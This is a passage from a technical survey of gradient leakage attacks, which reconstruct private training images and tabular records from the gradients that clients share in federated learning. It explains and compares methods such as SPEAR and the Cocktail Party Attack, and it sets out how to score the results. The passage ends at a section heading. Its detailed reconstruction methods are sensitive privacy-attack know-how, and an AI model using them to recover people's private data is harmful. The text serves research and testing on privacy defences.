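| Hard | 100.0 | 95.6 | 99.9 |

On smaller networks, trained and untrained, the accuracy was at least 98.7%, except on an untrained AlexNet with Flowers-17, where it was 94.6% for smoothing and 88.3% for mixup. The paper's summary of "above 95%" therefore slightly overstates the results. In every test of these smaller networks, the errors across all entries of a recovered label added up to less than 0.00025 on average.

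The method also tolerates some noise. On an untrained ResNet-18 with smoothed CIFAR-10 labels, it recovered all 100 labels when the noise added to the last layer's gradient had a variance of up to 0.01. At a variance of 0.1, accuracy fell to 45% with Gaussian noise and 36% with Laplace noise.

With the correct scale, the observer can work back through the earlier layers. On their unbiased four-layer network, Wang and colleagues reconstructed 100 images with smoothed labels at an average PSNR of 51.3 decibels, and 100 mixup blends at 66.8. The recovered last-layer features also help reconstruct inputs to convolutional networks. With squared distance and mixup, matching them instead of the last layer's gradient raised the PSNR on LeNet from 29.04 to 34.18.

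### How the search fails

Some failures come from the search itself. Wang and colleagues accept any λ whose loss is below a tiny threshold, and a false minimum occasionally gets below it. A stricter threshold and more particles help, but they slow the search.

Other wrong solutions come from very large values of λ. As λ grows, the prediction approaches a hard label and the error signal approaches zero, so the variance approaches zero whatever the private label was. The search therefore needs an upper limit on λ. But if a trained model's prediction is close to the label, the correct λ is also large and may exceed that limit.

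When a wrong prediction rounds to exactly 1, this method fails, as Zhao and colleagues' sign rule does, because both λ = 1 and λ = −1 give a perfect hard label. This is why the two methods had identical accuracy on hard labels.

The most worrying failure is a wrong assumption about the label pattern, because the result can look perfect. Suppose the private input to the unbiased three-class layer is (1, 2) with the mixup label (0.7, 0, 0.3), but the observer assumes label smoothing. Scaling the input by c ≈ 1.283 changes the label to (0.559, 0.220, 0.220), which matches a smoothing factor of 0.66. The gradient also matches, but both recovered input values are 28% too large. With more classes, the observer would usually notice the mistake, because no scale would make all the label entries other than the largest equal.

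### What else can fix the scale

Wang and colleagues conclude that a label can be recovered analytically only if some feature of its distribution is known. They support this with a smoothed label for which every λ between −2.00 and −1.33 gives valid probabilities and the same gradient. Their conclusion is right for smoothed labels when the observer has only the gradient and the model, but it is too strong as a general rule. Requiring the label's entries to be non-negative was enough to recover the hard label for the input (1, 2) above, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this sometimes happens.

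The observer may also know something about the input. Such knowledge matters too in attacks that reconstruct training data from a finished model's weights. In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved that, without prior knowledge of the data, one such attack has infinitely many perfect solutions. Some of them are arbitrarily far from the training set if the data doesn't span the whole input space. In their experiments, the attack worked less well when the attacker knew less about the data's range.

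If the first layer has no bias, one known input value can be enough to fix the scale of the recovered input. For example, if pixels range from 0 to 1 and the image contains a fully white pixel, the observer can rescale the result so that its largest value is 1. An input column that always equals 1 works even better, because its weight gradient is δ itself, just like a bias gradient.

Tabular data often contains the equivalent of such a column, because the columns that encode a category, such as marital status, always sum to 1. Adding their entries in row r of the weight gradient gives δ_r, and dividing the row by this total recovers the whole record exactly, even though the layer has no bias.

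## Recovering several inputs from one averaged gradient

When a client averages the gradients of several examples, the exact gradient of a layer with a bias no longer guarantees a unique set of inputs, because different batches can produce the same average. Recovering the inputs then depends on another property of the data or the network that rules out the wrong batches.

### What averaging does to the bias ratio

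For a batch of B examples, the client shares

weight gradient = (1/B) Σ δ_i x_iᵀ,  bias gradient = (1/B) Σ δ_i

Each example contributes its own outer product. Dividing row r of the weight gradient by entry r of the bias gradient gives

Σ δ_ir x_i / Σ δ_ir

where δ_ir is entry r of example i's error signal. The factor 1/B cancels. The ratio is a mixture in which input x_i has the weight δ_ir / Σ δ_jr, and these weights sum to 1.

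Suppose the two inputs are (1, 2) and (3, 0). If their error signals in one row are 0.2 and 0.3, the inputs' weights are 0.4 and 0.6, and the bias ratio is (2.2, 0.8), which lies between the two inputs. If the error signals are −0.2 and 0.3, the weights are −2 and 3, and the ratio is (7, −4), which is far from both. If they are −0.3 and 0.3, the bias gradient is zero and the ratio doesn't exist, although the weight gradient still does.

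The ratios (2.2, 0.8) and (7, −4) both lie on the straight line through the two private inputs. Two different ratios therefore determine that line, but not where the inputs are on it. With three inputs, the ratios lie on a plane, and with B inputs, they lie on a flat surface of at most B − 1 dimensions.

The observer can usually also tell how many examples are in the batch. If the inputs are linearly independent and the error signals are too, the rank of the weight gradient (its number of linearly independent rows) equals the batch size.

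### Different batches with the same gradient

If the B private inputs are the rows of a matrix X and their error signals are the columns of a matrix Δ, the averaged weight gradient is ΔX/B. The averaged bias gradient is Δ1/B, where 1 is a column of ones.

Now take any invertible B × B matrix Q whose rows each sum to 1. Replace the inputs by QX, so that every new input is a mixture of the private ones, and replace the error signals by ΔQ⁻¹. The weight gradient stays the same because

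(ΔQ⁻¹)(QX) = ΔX

The bias gradient also stays the same under this mixing ambiguity. The rows of Q sum to 1, so Q1 = 1 and therefore Q⁻¹1 = 1.

In a lone softmax layer, the observer can produce the new error signals by choosing suitable labels. If x′_i is row i of QX and δ′_i is column i of ΔQ⁻¹, the label has to be

y′_i = p(x′_i) − δ′_i

As with the scale ambiguity, each label's entries always sum to 1, so the new batch matches the gradient perfectly whenever no label has a negative entry.

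The table gives an example for the earlier three-class layer, now with its bias. The rows of Q are (1.5, −0.5) and (0.25, 0.75).

| | Private batch | Another batch with the same gradient |
|---|---|---|
| First input | (1, 2) | (0, 3) |
| First label | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.540, 0.419, 0.040) |
| Second input | (3, 0) | (2.5, 0.5) |
| Second label | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.072, 0.791, 0.137) |

For both batches, the first row of the averaged weight gradient is about (0.937, −0.555) and the first entry of the bias gradient is about 0.127. The other rows match as well, so the matching loss is zero even though neither of the new inputs is in the private batch.

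Q has B² entries, and the condition on its row sums determines B of them, which leaves B(B − 1) free. A single example therefore has no free entries, a pair has two and a batch of eight has 56. Without a bias, the rows of Q can have any sum, so all B² entries are free, and the one free entry for a single example is the scale ambiguity.

### What labels and later layers rule out

When the model is a single softmax layer and the labels are smoothed, a continuous range of dummy batches around the private batch always matches the gradient exactly, for the same reason that the scale ambiguity exists.

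Hard labels rule out more alternative batches because their zeros can't decrease. If the private labels in the example had been (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), every small mixing of the two inputs would have made some label entry negative. An observer who also requires the dummy labels to be hard imposes K − 1 conditions per example, where K is the number of classes, or B(K − 1) in total. With fewer examples than classes, these conditions outnumber the B(B − 1) free numbers, so usually only the private batch fits, in any order. This counting argument is not a proof, and the two-class twins of the previous section are an exception even for one example.

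Hard labels are no longer enough to determine the inputs when there are at least as many examples as classes. The gradient of a softmax layer with K classes, d inputs and a bias contains only (K − 1)(d + 1) independent numbers, since its rows sum to zero. For 10 classes and CIFAR images of 3,072 values, that is 27,657 numbers. Nine images contain 27,648 unknown values and ten contain 30,720, so ten images generally can't be determined even if the observer knows all their labels.

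With hidden layers, far fewer dummy batches match the gradient. In a single softmax layer, the observer can produce almost any error signal by adjusting the label. In a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons followed by a 10-class output, the observer has only nine free label values per example with which to reproduce 1,000 error-signal entries, and must also match the gradients of the later layers. A mixed batch rarely satisfies all of these conditions.

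A first layer that is too narrow leaves an ambiguity that no later layer can remove. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Security Boundary of Data Reconstruction via Neuron Exclusivity Analysis*, proved that infinitely many batches can share a gradient when the batch has more examples than the first layer has neurons. The reason is simple. If the layer has fewer neurons than inputs, there is a direction v that its weights ignore, so Wv = 0. Adding c_i v to each input x_i leaves every score unchanged, and with it every prediction and error signal. Only the first weight gradient could reveal the change, and it changes by

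(1/B)(Σ c_i δ_i) vᵀ

With more examples than neurons, this sum can be zero even when the numbers c_i are not all zero. Pan and colleagues built such a batch of eight images for a network with seven neurons in its first layer. Almost every image was unrecognisable, but the batch's gradient differed from the true one by only about 10⁻⁸.

Their theorem also assumes that no neuron in the first layer responds to just one example. The argument above holds for the batch as a whole without that assumption. If a neuron responds to only one example, that example's c_i must be zero, so its input is uniquely determined, but the remaining examples can still be ambiguous.

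### DLG on batches

Zhu and colleagues had none of this analysis when they extended DLG to batches in 2019. They found that updating all the dummy inputs at once converged too slowly, and changed the method to update one dummy input and its label at each step, taking the examples in turn. On CIFAR images and ResNet-20, a convolutional network, the attack then needed the following numbers of iterations:

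| Batch size | Iterations | Iterations per example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 270 |
| 2 | 602 | 301 |
| 4 | 1,173 | 293 |
| 8 | 2,711 | 339 |

Zhu and colleagues thought convergence was slow because a batch of N examples can appear in N! orders with the same gradient (40,320 for a batch of eight), making it hard for the optimiser to choose a direction. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. With their change, the number of iterations per example stayed nearly constant, so the search did not grow as fast as the number of orders.

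An observer learns just as much from a batch recovered in the wrong order. Mixing is more serious because it changes the inputs themselves. The batch images that Zhu and colleagues show have more wrong pixels than their single-image results but are still close to the originals, so mixing evidently wasn't a major obstacle for eight small images in a deep network.

### Independent inputs

*Cocktail Party Attack* (Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first attack to work well on large batches. It treats each row of the weight gradient as a different mixture of the private inputs, then separates the inputs with independent component analysis, a classic method that doesn't need to know how the signals were mixed. The same method can separate the voices at a party when several microphones each record a different mixture of them.

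Their attack searches for an unmixing matrix U and multiplies the gradient by it to get the inputs. It needs no dummy gradient and no labels. The search favours a U with three properties:

- The recovered values don't follow a Gaussian distribution. Mixtures of independent signals tend to look more Gaussian than the signals themselves.
- The rows of U point in different directions. Kariyappa and colleagues first rescale the gradients so that this condition corresponds to uncorrelated inputs.
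- The recovered images are smooth, as measured by total variation.

U has one row and one column per example, so its size doesn't depend on the size of the inputs. For 64 Tiny-ImageNet images, the search adjusts 4,096 numbers, whereas gradient matching adjusts 786,432.

Kariyappa and colleagues compared their attack with the cosine attack from *Inverting Gradients* on a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons. They scored the recovered images with LPIPS, a perceptual distance where lower is better. For 64 Tiny-ImageNet images, their attack scored 0.217 and the cosine attack scored 0.620. For 256 CIFAR-10 images, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.610 and 0.614. Their attack needs at least as many neurons as examples, so 256 images is the most it can handle on this network.

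They also removed one property at a time, using 32 Tiny-ImageNet images. The score rose from 0.081 to 0.092 without the non-Gaussian term, to 0.368 without smoothness, and to 0.546 without different directions, in which case the search found the same image repeatedly. Their main results give 0.164 for the full attack at this batch size, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact scores. Smoothness therefore contributes much to the attack's success on images, and tabular data lacks it.

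Independent component analysis can't determine the sign of a signal, so a recovered image may be a negative. Kariyappa and colleagues propose looking at both versions and choosing the better one, which is easy for a photograph but not for a row of standardised measurements. Using the bias gradient works better, because it equals the sum of all the examples' error signals divided by B. This condition fixes the sign and scale of each input once the directions are right.

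On convolutional networks, the attack first recovers the features that enter a fully connected layer and then the images. Bouros and Liavas later adopted this two-stage approach. On VGG-16, a large image classifier, the average LPIPS was 0.483 for 32 photographs and 0.509 for 1,024. These scores are poor compared with those above, but they hardly worsen as the batch grows.

### The zeros that ReLU leaves

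When a hidden layer is followed by ReLU, the observer can use the zeros in the layer's error signals, which are a more definite clue than independence. A neuron that is inactive for an example has an error signal of exactly zero for that example, and at the start of training this makes about half the entries of Δ zero. Barring coincidence, a mixture of two columns of Δ is zero only where both columns are zero, so the true error signals are the ones with the most zeros.

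*SPEAR* (2024) uses this to recover whole batches exactly, which earlier attacks by an honest-but-curious server had achieved only for single examples. Ignoring the factor 1/B, it works as follows:

1. Split the weight gradient into two factors, L and R, with a standard matrix decomposition. L has one column per example, and R has one row per example. These factors are a mixed version of the true ones, so Δ = LQ and X = Q⁻¹R for some unknown Q.
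2. Pick B − 1 rows of L at random and find the direction q that is at right angles to all of them.
3. Compute Lq. If one example was inactive at all B − 1 of the chosen neurons, and the rows are independent, Lq is that example's error signal up to a scale factor, and about half its entries are zero. Otherwise it is a mixture with few zeros, and the attack discards it.
4. Repeat until there are enough different directions, then choose the set of B whose zeros best agree with the neurons that the reconstructed inputs would leave inactive.
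5. Use the bias gradient to fix the scales, and calculate X.

This method doesn't use the labels, so it also works when they are soft. Its drawback is that it needs many random picks. The chance that a particular example is inactive at all B − 1 neurons is about 1 in 2^(B−1), so each extra example nearly doubles the number of picks needed. For a batch of 16, the expected number is about 180,000.

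With batches of 20 and layers of 200 neurons, *SPEAR* recovered 99% of the batches on each of several image sets, including photographs of 720 × 720 pixels, in under three minutes each. With batches of 24, the figure fell to 63%, because more of them needed over two billion picks. On batches of 16 census records, *SPEAR* recovered every categorical entry, while the attack by Vero and colleagues recovered 97%. *SPEAR*'s average error on the numerical columns was 20.4, compared with 4,922.7 for the other attack, even though only the other attack had the true labels.

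Gradient matching can speed up the random picks. A rough reconstruction shows which neurons were probably inactive for each example, and the attack can then choose its rows from those. In a small test on ten batches of 100 images, the cosine attack alone averaged 32.8 dB. Combined with *SPEAR*, it averaged 81.5 dB and recovered six of the ten batches exactly.

*SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the random picks with a search. It starts from a random direction q and adjusts it to minimise the sum of the absolute values of Lq, keeping q at length 1. This sum tends to be smallest where many entries are zero, so the search moves towards the true error signals. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 batches recovered almost perfectly, based on 100 batches per setting.

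| Neurons in the layer | Batch size | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% |

A simpler optimiser did worse in most settings but recovered 77% of the batches of 210. At each width, the attack fails above a certain batch size, and this limit grows slightly more slowly than the width. *SPEAR++* describes the running time as polynomial in the batch size. But all its tests used a million random starts, so they show how well the attack works with that many starts, not how the running time grows.

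Both attacks need a batch no larger than the number of neurons or the number of input values. *No More Guessing* argues that this rarely holds for tabular data, where records are short and batches can be large. The attacks also depend on ReLU. A sigmoid or tanh layer has no exact zeros in its error signals, and neither does a lone softmax layer. (If the softmax layer's own inputs come from a ReLU, they contain zeros that *SPEAR* can use instead.)

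### Recovering one example and subtracting it

If a neuron is active for only one example in the batch, its row of the weight gradient comes from that example alone, and dividing the row by the neuron's bias gradient gives that example's input. Pan and colleagues showed that a direct calculation can recover the whole batch, with hard labels, if every example has at least two such neurons in the last ReLU layer and at least one in each earlier layer.

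Large batches rarely meet this condition. A neuron's active region is one side of a flat boundary, so an input that is a weighted average of the others can never be the only one to activate a neuron. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi get around this by subtracting each recovered example's contribution from the gradient, which can leave some neuron's gradient with a contribution from only one other example.

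Suppose that, for the earlier inputs (1, 2) and (3, 0), one neuron responds only to (1, 2) and a second responds to both, with error signals of 0.2 and 0.3 respectively. Before averaging, the second neuron's weight gradient is (1.1, 0.4) and its bias gradient is 0.5. The observer recovers (1, 2) from the first neuron's gradients and finds its label. Running this input and label through the model gives the input's error signal at the second neuron, 0.2. Subtracting the input's contribution leaves a weight gradient of (0.9, 0) and a bias gradient of 0.3, and dividing the first by the second gives the other input, (3, 0).

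The observer needs to know which ratios are real inputs, because subtracting a mixture would spoil every later step. To check a candidate, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi run it through the model and compute, for every possible class, the error signals it would produce at the neurons it came from. Only a real input has a class that reproduces the observed bias gradient exactly, and that class is its label. The check requires no knowledge of the private data. It is especially useful for tabular records, since a person can't tell a wrong record from a right one by looking at it.

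The check as described assumes hard labels, which give only K possibilities. An unrestricted soft label has K − 1 unknown numbers, so the observer would need at least K − 1 neurons that respond only to that example to find the label, and at least one more to certify the input. Label smoothing with an unknown factor adds only one unknown, so it would be much easier to handle.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested the attack on a network with 1,000 ReLU neurons and random initial weights. The table gives the average percentage of examples that an honest-but-curious server recovered from a single gradient.

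| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7 | 94.7 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 100.0 | 100.0 | 24.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 99.4 | 66.6 | 21.5 |
| Phone motion records | 100.0 | 47.5 | 11.5 |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 48.4 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

Their abstract reports recovery of 94–100% of ImageNet batches at sizes up to 128. The percentages are in fact shares of examples, averaged over batches. Their conclusion extends the claim to image benchmarks in general, which is too broad, since MNIST and CIFAR-10 fall well short of it at 128. (A server that alters the biases can recover most examples from batches of several hundred.)

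The attack works on a random network because real inputs share a common average, and a neuron whose weights point away from that average responds only to unusual inputs. If every neuron instead responded to each example independently with probability one half, the chance that a given neuron responded to exactly one example out of 100 would be about 10⁻²⁸. The unusual inputs, which in photographs tend to be darker than the rest, are exposed first. An average recovery rate therefore understates the risk to people whose data is unusual. In one batch of 256, the attack recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 examples in successive rounds, 61 in total, and then stopped.

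On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 neurons, this attack and *SPEAR++* both recover nearly everything at around 64 examples and much less beyond 100. Their scores aren't directly comparable, though, because one measures recovered examples and the other measures whole recovered batches.

### Gradient matching with subspace constraints

Bouros and Liavas return to dummy inputs and soft labels, and use the gradient's structure to limit the search. They test four versions that combine two choices.

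The first choice is the surface on which the inputs must lie. The linear version uses all linear combinations of the weight gradient's rows. The affine version uses only combinations of the bias ratios with coefficients that sum to 1, which removes one dimension. For the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 0), the linear surface is the whole plane, which doesn't restrict the inputs, and the affine surface is the line through them.

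The second choice is how strictly to keep the dummy inputs on the surface. The hard version describes each dummy input by its position on the surface, so the input can't leave the surface. For 16 CIFAR images and the affine surface, this reduces the search from 49,152 numbers to 240. The soft version adjusts the pixels as usual and adds a penalty for the squared distance from the surface. Both versions apply similar penalties to the inputs of the later layers.

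Bouros and Liavas believe they are the first to recognise the affine constraint explicitly. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also note that the weights in a bias ratio sum to 1, but they don't use this to guide a search.

The constraint narrows the search but can't resolve the mixing ambiguity by itself, because every mixed batch QX lies on the same surface as the private one. Resolving it also requires matching the other layers' gradients. The table gives the average LPIPS over five CIFAR-10 batches for a trained three-layer ReLU network, with unknown labels.

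| Attack | 16 images | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inverting Gradients* | 0.206 | 0.350 | 0.482 | 0.565 | 0.597 |
| Cocktail Party Attack | 0.162 | 0.205 | 0.286 | 0.517 | 0.577 |
| Soft linear | 0.077 | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.504 | 0.580 |
| Hard linear | 0.135 | 0.277 | 0.450 | 0.544 | 0.587 |
| Soft affine | 0.161 | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.474 | 0.587 |
| Hard affine | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.307 | 0.484 | 0.587 |

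All four versions beat plain gradient matching at every size, but none is always the best. At 256 images, all six attacks do about equally badly. The results also depend heavily on the network. On Tiny-ImageNet with ReLU, the Cocktail Party Attack was clearly better for 32 or more images, because the second layer had too few active neurons to estimate a surface. With LeakyReLU and 128 images, the soft affine version scored 0.092 and the Cocktail Party Attack scored 0.274.

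Bouros and Liavas left *SPEAR* and *SPEAR++* out of the comparison because they wanted attacks that work with any activation function. Anyone testing a network whose first layer is followed by ReLU should still try these exact methods first.

### Known labels and overestimated batches

The large gains from known labels in recovering VGG-16's features came from the hard linear version. Without labels, the Cocktail Party Attack was best for every batch size except 16. For 256 images, its average cosine similarity to the true features was 0.919, compared with 0.658 for the best of the four new versions. With the true labels, the hard linear version did better than the Cocktail Party Attack at every batch size.

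The affine versions benefited less in large batches. With known labels, the hard affine version was essentially perfect for 16 images but reached only 0.723 for 256, although its constraint is tighter than the linear version's. Bouros and Liavas do not explain why.

They also found that searching for more inputs than the batch contains can help. The table gives the LPIPS of the soft affine version on CIFAR-10, with the assumed batch size in brackets.

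| True batch size | Assumed too small | Assumed correctly | Assumed too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.236 (12) | 0.161 | 0.034 (32) |
| 32 | 0.221 (26) | 0.137 | 0.043 (64) |
| 64 | 0.261 (56) | 0.206 | 0.200 (96) |
| 128 | 0.452 (112) | 0.474 | 0.483 (160) |

With the correct size, two dummy inputs often converge to the same private image, which leaves another image unrecovered. Spare dummy inputs give the search more chances to find the missing one. On VGG-16 with unknown labels, assuming 32 images instead of 16 raised the hard linear version's similarity from 0.922 to 0.999, about as much as knowing the labels did. The benefit fades as batches grow, and at 128 the soft affine version did slightly worse. (The apparent gain from assuming 112 images instead of 128 is an artefact, because the score then covers only 112 images.)

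These scores cover only the best reconstructions, up to the true batch size, selected using the private images. An attacker would have to discard duplicates and failures without those images. Bouros and Liavas consider this straightforward for images. For tabular records, the attacker would need a test such as Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's certificate, which works only if the reconstruction is nearly exact and a neuron responds to that input alone.

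## Testing realistic training set-ups and scoring the result

Unlike an attacker, a tester who has the private data can measure how close each reconstruction comes to it. The measurement is of little use unless the metric suits the data and the tester knows how a guess made without the gradients would score.

### Scores for one input

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between matching entries of the true and recovered inputs. PSNR puts the same number on a logarithmic scale:

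PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M² / MSE)

Here M is the largest possible value, which is 1 for pixels between 0 and 1. An MSE of 0.01, which means a typical pixel is wrong by 0.1, then gives 20 dB. Each tenfold drop in MSE adds 10 dB.

Both scores compare images pixel by pixel, so a recognisable picture scores badly if it has shifted slightly. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem with ImageNet photographs in *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions*. One attack recovered a recognisable dog, but its head was too far to the left, so the pixel error was high. They switched to LPIPS, which runs both images through a trained network and measures the distance between the resulting features.

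SSIM compares small windows of the two images, x and x′:

SSIM = (2μμ′ + c₁)(2s + c₂) / ((μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂))

In each window, μ and μ′ are the average brightnesses, σ² and σ′² the variances, and s the covariance. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1, but the score isn't a percentage. *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its attack's SSIM of 0.68 as 68% similarity, yet its three volunteers saw a strong overlap in content in only 20.4% of the image pairs. For a rival attack with an SSIM of 0.55, they saw a strong overlap in 0.35% of pairs, so a modest difference in SSIM corresponded to an almost sixtyfold difference in recognisable images. Valadi and colleagues likewise saw partial structure in an image that scored 0.387 and only faint colour in one that scored 0.343.

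Cosine similarity is the usual score for the features inside a network. It ignores vector length, so it can't reveal an error of scale. It also needs a baseline, because ReLU outputs are never negative and even unrelated vectors of them tend to have positive similarity. The average is about 0.32 for two unrelated vectors made by applying ReLU to standard Gaussian values, and about 0.75 for two vectors of uniform random numbers between 0 and 1.

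Tabular records mix categories and numbers. Vero and colleagues count a category as correct if it matches exactly, and a number as correct if it falls within a set tolerance of the true value. They report the share of correct entries.

### Scores for a batch

The outputs of a batch attack come in no particular order, so the tester has to pair them with the true inputs. Fan and colleagues pair each true image with the most similar output. This lets one output count for several inputs, which makes an attack that returns a blurry average look better than it is. A one-to-one pairing with the smallest total error is stricter.

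Duplicate outputs need a separate count because they can hide missed records. If the private records are A, B, C and D and the attack returns A, A, A and B, every output is a real record, but the attack has missed C and D. The share of distinct private records recovered within a stated tolerance is therefore more informative than the share of outputs that match a real record.

Averages can mislead too. If one image in a batch of four is reconstructed at 80 dB and the others at 10 dB, the average PSNR is 27.5 dB, although three of the four reconstructions failed. Zhang and colleagues found that the same amount of gradient noise protected some images and classes much better than others. A tester should report the spread of scores, or at least the score of the most accurately reconstructed image.

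The mix of classes in the test batches also affects reconstruction quality. Guo and colleagues attacked batches of four CIFAR-10 images with the method from *Inverting Gradients*. The PSNR was 22.03 dB when all four classes differed and 14.03 dB when all four images shared a class. Images of the same class had similar gradients, which made them hard to tell apart during the search.

### Controls

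The most useful control for a fully connected first layer is a run on a single example whose input is known. The tester computes the example's gradient, takes the bias ratio and compares it with the input. If they don't match, the client has altered the gradient or the tester has captured the wrong numbers, and there is no point in starting a search. If they match, the tester runs gradient matching on the same gradient, and any failure must come from the search.

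Restarting the attack several times shows whether a result depends on luck, as long as the tester selects a run by its matching loss and uses the private input only to score the final result.

A third control is a guess made without the gradient. For images, a plain picture in the data's average colour is enough. If the pixels have a standard deviation of σ around that colour, the plain picture's PSNR is about −20 log₁₀ σ. CIFAR-100's pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.27, so the plain picture gets roughly 11.5 dB, and a reconstruction that scores 11 dB does no better than this guess. For 32 census records, Vero and colleagues got 57.7% of the entries right by drawing each one at random from the values in its column.

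A control without the true gradient is essential for attacks that use an image generator. Guo and colleagues gave one such attack random noise instead of the gradient, along with the correct label, and it still produced plausible images of the right kind from the generator and label alone.

### Why a low matching loss is not enough

A tester can't judge a reconstruction from its matching loss without knowing how much loss a given image error produces. Fan and colleagues attacked small ReLU networks with the method of Zhao and colleagues. The gradient distance settled at a seemingly small 0.15 to 0.2, but the recovered images were very noisy, at 10 to 11 dB. They then added noise to the true images, and even when they changed every pixel by 16/255, the average gradient distance stayed below 0.1. The search had therefore not converged, and neither restarts nor temporarily larger steps helped.

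A tester can repeat this calibration with any model. Dividing the squared distance by the squared length of the true gradient also helps, because a dummy gradient of zero then always scores 1. In the earlier three-class example, the search started at a matching loss of 3.78, which is 1.00 on this relative scale.

A tiny relative loss can accompany a large input error if the gradient barely responds to some changes in the input. Zhang and colleagues measure this response with J, the matrix of derivatives of the gradient with respect to the input. Near the private input, moving a distance d along an eigenvector of JJᵀ with eigenvalue λ changes the gradient by about √λ · d. In their small convolutional network, the smallest eigenvalues were around 0.01 and the largest above 1. With λ = 0.01, a gradient distance of 0.01 allows an input error of 0.1. In a layer without biases, the scale ambiguity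 allows a wrong input to give a loss of exactly zero.

People can often judge a recovered image by looking at it, for example by checking whether a recovered face looks like a face. A recovered census record with an age of 43, a clerical job and a 40-hour week looks equally plausible whether it is right or wrong, and *No More Guessing* shows wrong records of this kind beside real ones. The attacker can't compute the usual scores, because they require the private data. *No More Guessing* points out that an attack with a 10% recovery rate is a serious threat, but is much less useful if the attacker can't tell which 10% is right.

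Vero and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in which the attacker repeats the search 10 to 30 times, measures how much the runs agree on each entry, and trusts the quarter of the entries with the most agreement. Agreement is only indirect evidence that an entry is correct, since all the runs may settle on the same common value even if it is wrong. Some batch attacks provide certificates, which are stronger evidence when their conditions hold.

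### Trained weights

When a confident model's error signal is close to zero, the bias ratio still recovers the input from an unaltered gradient, but gradient matching gets harder. Any dummy input that the model also classifies confidently has a tiny gradient, so its squared distance from the true gradient is tiny too.

Guo and colleagues found that training also makes the gradients of different images more alike, and that the attack from *Inverting Gradients* did worse on trained models than on untrained ones. *CENSOR* (2025) tested five attacks and concluded that the threat lies mostly in the first few epochs (passes over the training data).

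Fan and colleagues' stronger attack weakens that conclusion. They attacked ResNet10, a small convolutional network, on microscope images of lung and colon tissue. The table gives the PSNR in decibels for the first round of training, with random weights and with weights pretrained on ImageNet. ROGS is the rival attack from the SSIM comparison.

| Attack | Batch size | Random weights | Pretrained weights |
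|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 32 | 19.62 | 17.73 |
| Fan and colleagues | 64 | 18.32 | 16.06 |
| ROGS | 32 | 13.95 | 10.44 |
| ROGS | 64 | 12.04 | 10.27 |

Pretraining raised the MSE of the stronger attack by about 55% at a batch size of 32, which made its reconstructions meaningfully worse but did not come close to full protection. The main tests also included attacks as late as round 10,000.

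A test on a new model should cover several stages of training. Error signals can be large even with pretrained weights, because a client who fine-tunes on new classes usually starts with an untrained output layer.

### Weight initialisation

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of setting LeNet's random initial weights, with Gaussian noise added to the gradients. Uniform weights between −0.5 and 0.5 leaked the most, followed by normal weights with a variance of 0.5. The Kaiming and Xavier methods, which scale the weights to the size of each layer, leaked the least.

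In a layer with 784 inputs, Kaiming weights have a standard deviation of about 0.05, compared with 0.29 for those uniform weights. Larger weights make the prediction, and so the error signal, more sensitive to the input. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Kaiming and Xavier initialization keep the activations in a normal range, which brings JJᵀ closer to having zero eigenvalues. DLG's early demonstrations used wide uniform weights, so they overstate how much a network with ordinary initial weights leaks.

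Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *The Gradient Puppeteer* that leading passive attacks can fail completely under common initialisations. But Fan and colleagues obtained 19.62 dB with PyTorch's default random weights, so this isn't a general rule.

Xiang and colleagues also state that all-zero weights produce all-zero gradients, which is wrong for a single softmax layer. Zero weights and biases give each of the K classes the same probability, so the error signal is 1/K − y. This is not zero for any hard label, and the input can be recovered from the weight gradient as usual. In a deeper network with zero weights, no error signal reaches the first layer, so its gradient is zero.

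### Dropout

At each training step, dropout switches off each neuron with probability p and divides the remaining outputs by 1 − p. An observer who doesn't know which neurons were off computes the dummy gradient in a slightly different network, where even the private input doesn't produce the observed gradient.

*Dropout is NOT All You Need to Prevent Gradient Leakage* (Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland, 2022) measures the effect on a fully connected network and a vision transformer. The table gives the SSIM on CIFAR-10 for the *Inverting Gradients* attack, first without and then with knowledge of the client's dropout masks (the lists of neurons that were off).

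| Dropout rate | Fully connected, masks unknown | Masks known | Transformer, masks unknown | Masks known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – | 0.87 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

For the transformer, dropout at a rate of 0.25 removed almost all visible leakage and raised accuracy from 64.5% to 70.8%, but the last column shows that the gradient still contained the image. Scheliga and colleagues therefore adjusted the masks along with the dummy input, letting each mask entry take any value between 0 and 1, and again obtained close reconstructions. Valadi and colleagues note that inferring masks works reliably only for batches of fewer than four.

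Dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient doesn't require the dropout masks. If dropout follows the first layer, it multiplies both gradients by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Any active neuron that dropout leaves on therefore still gives the exact input of a single example. If dropout acts on the input itself, the ratio gives the input with some entries missing and the rest enlarged. With batches, dropout can help the observer, because fewer examples contribute to each neuron's gradient.

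### Several local steps

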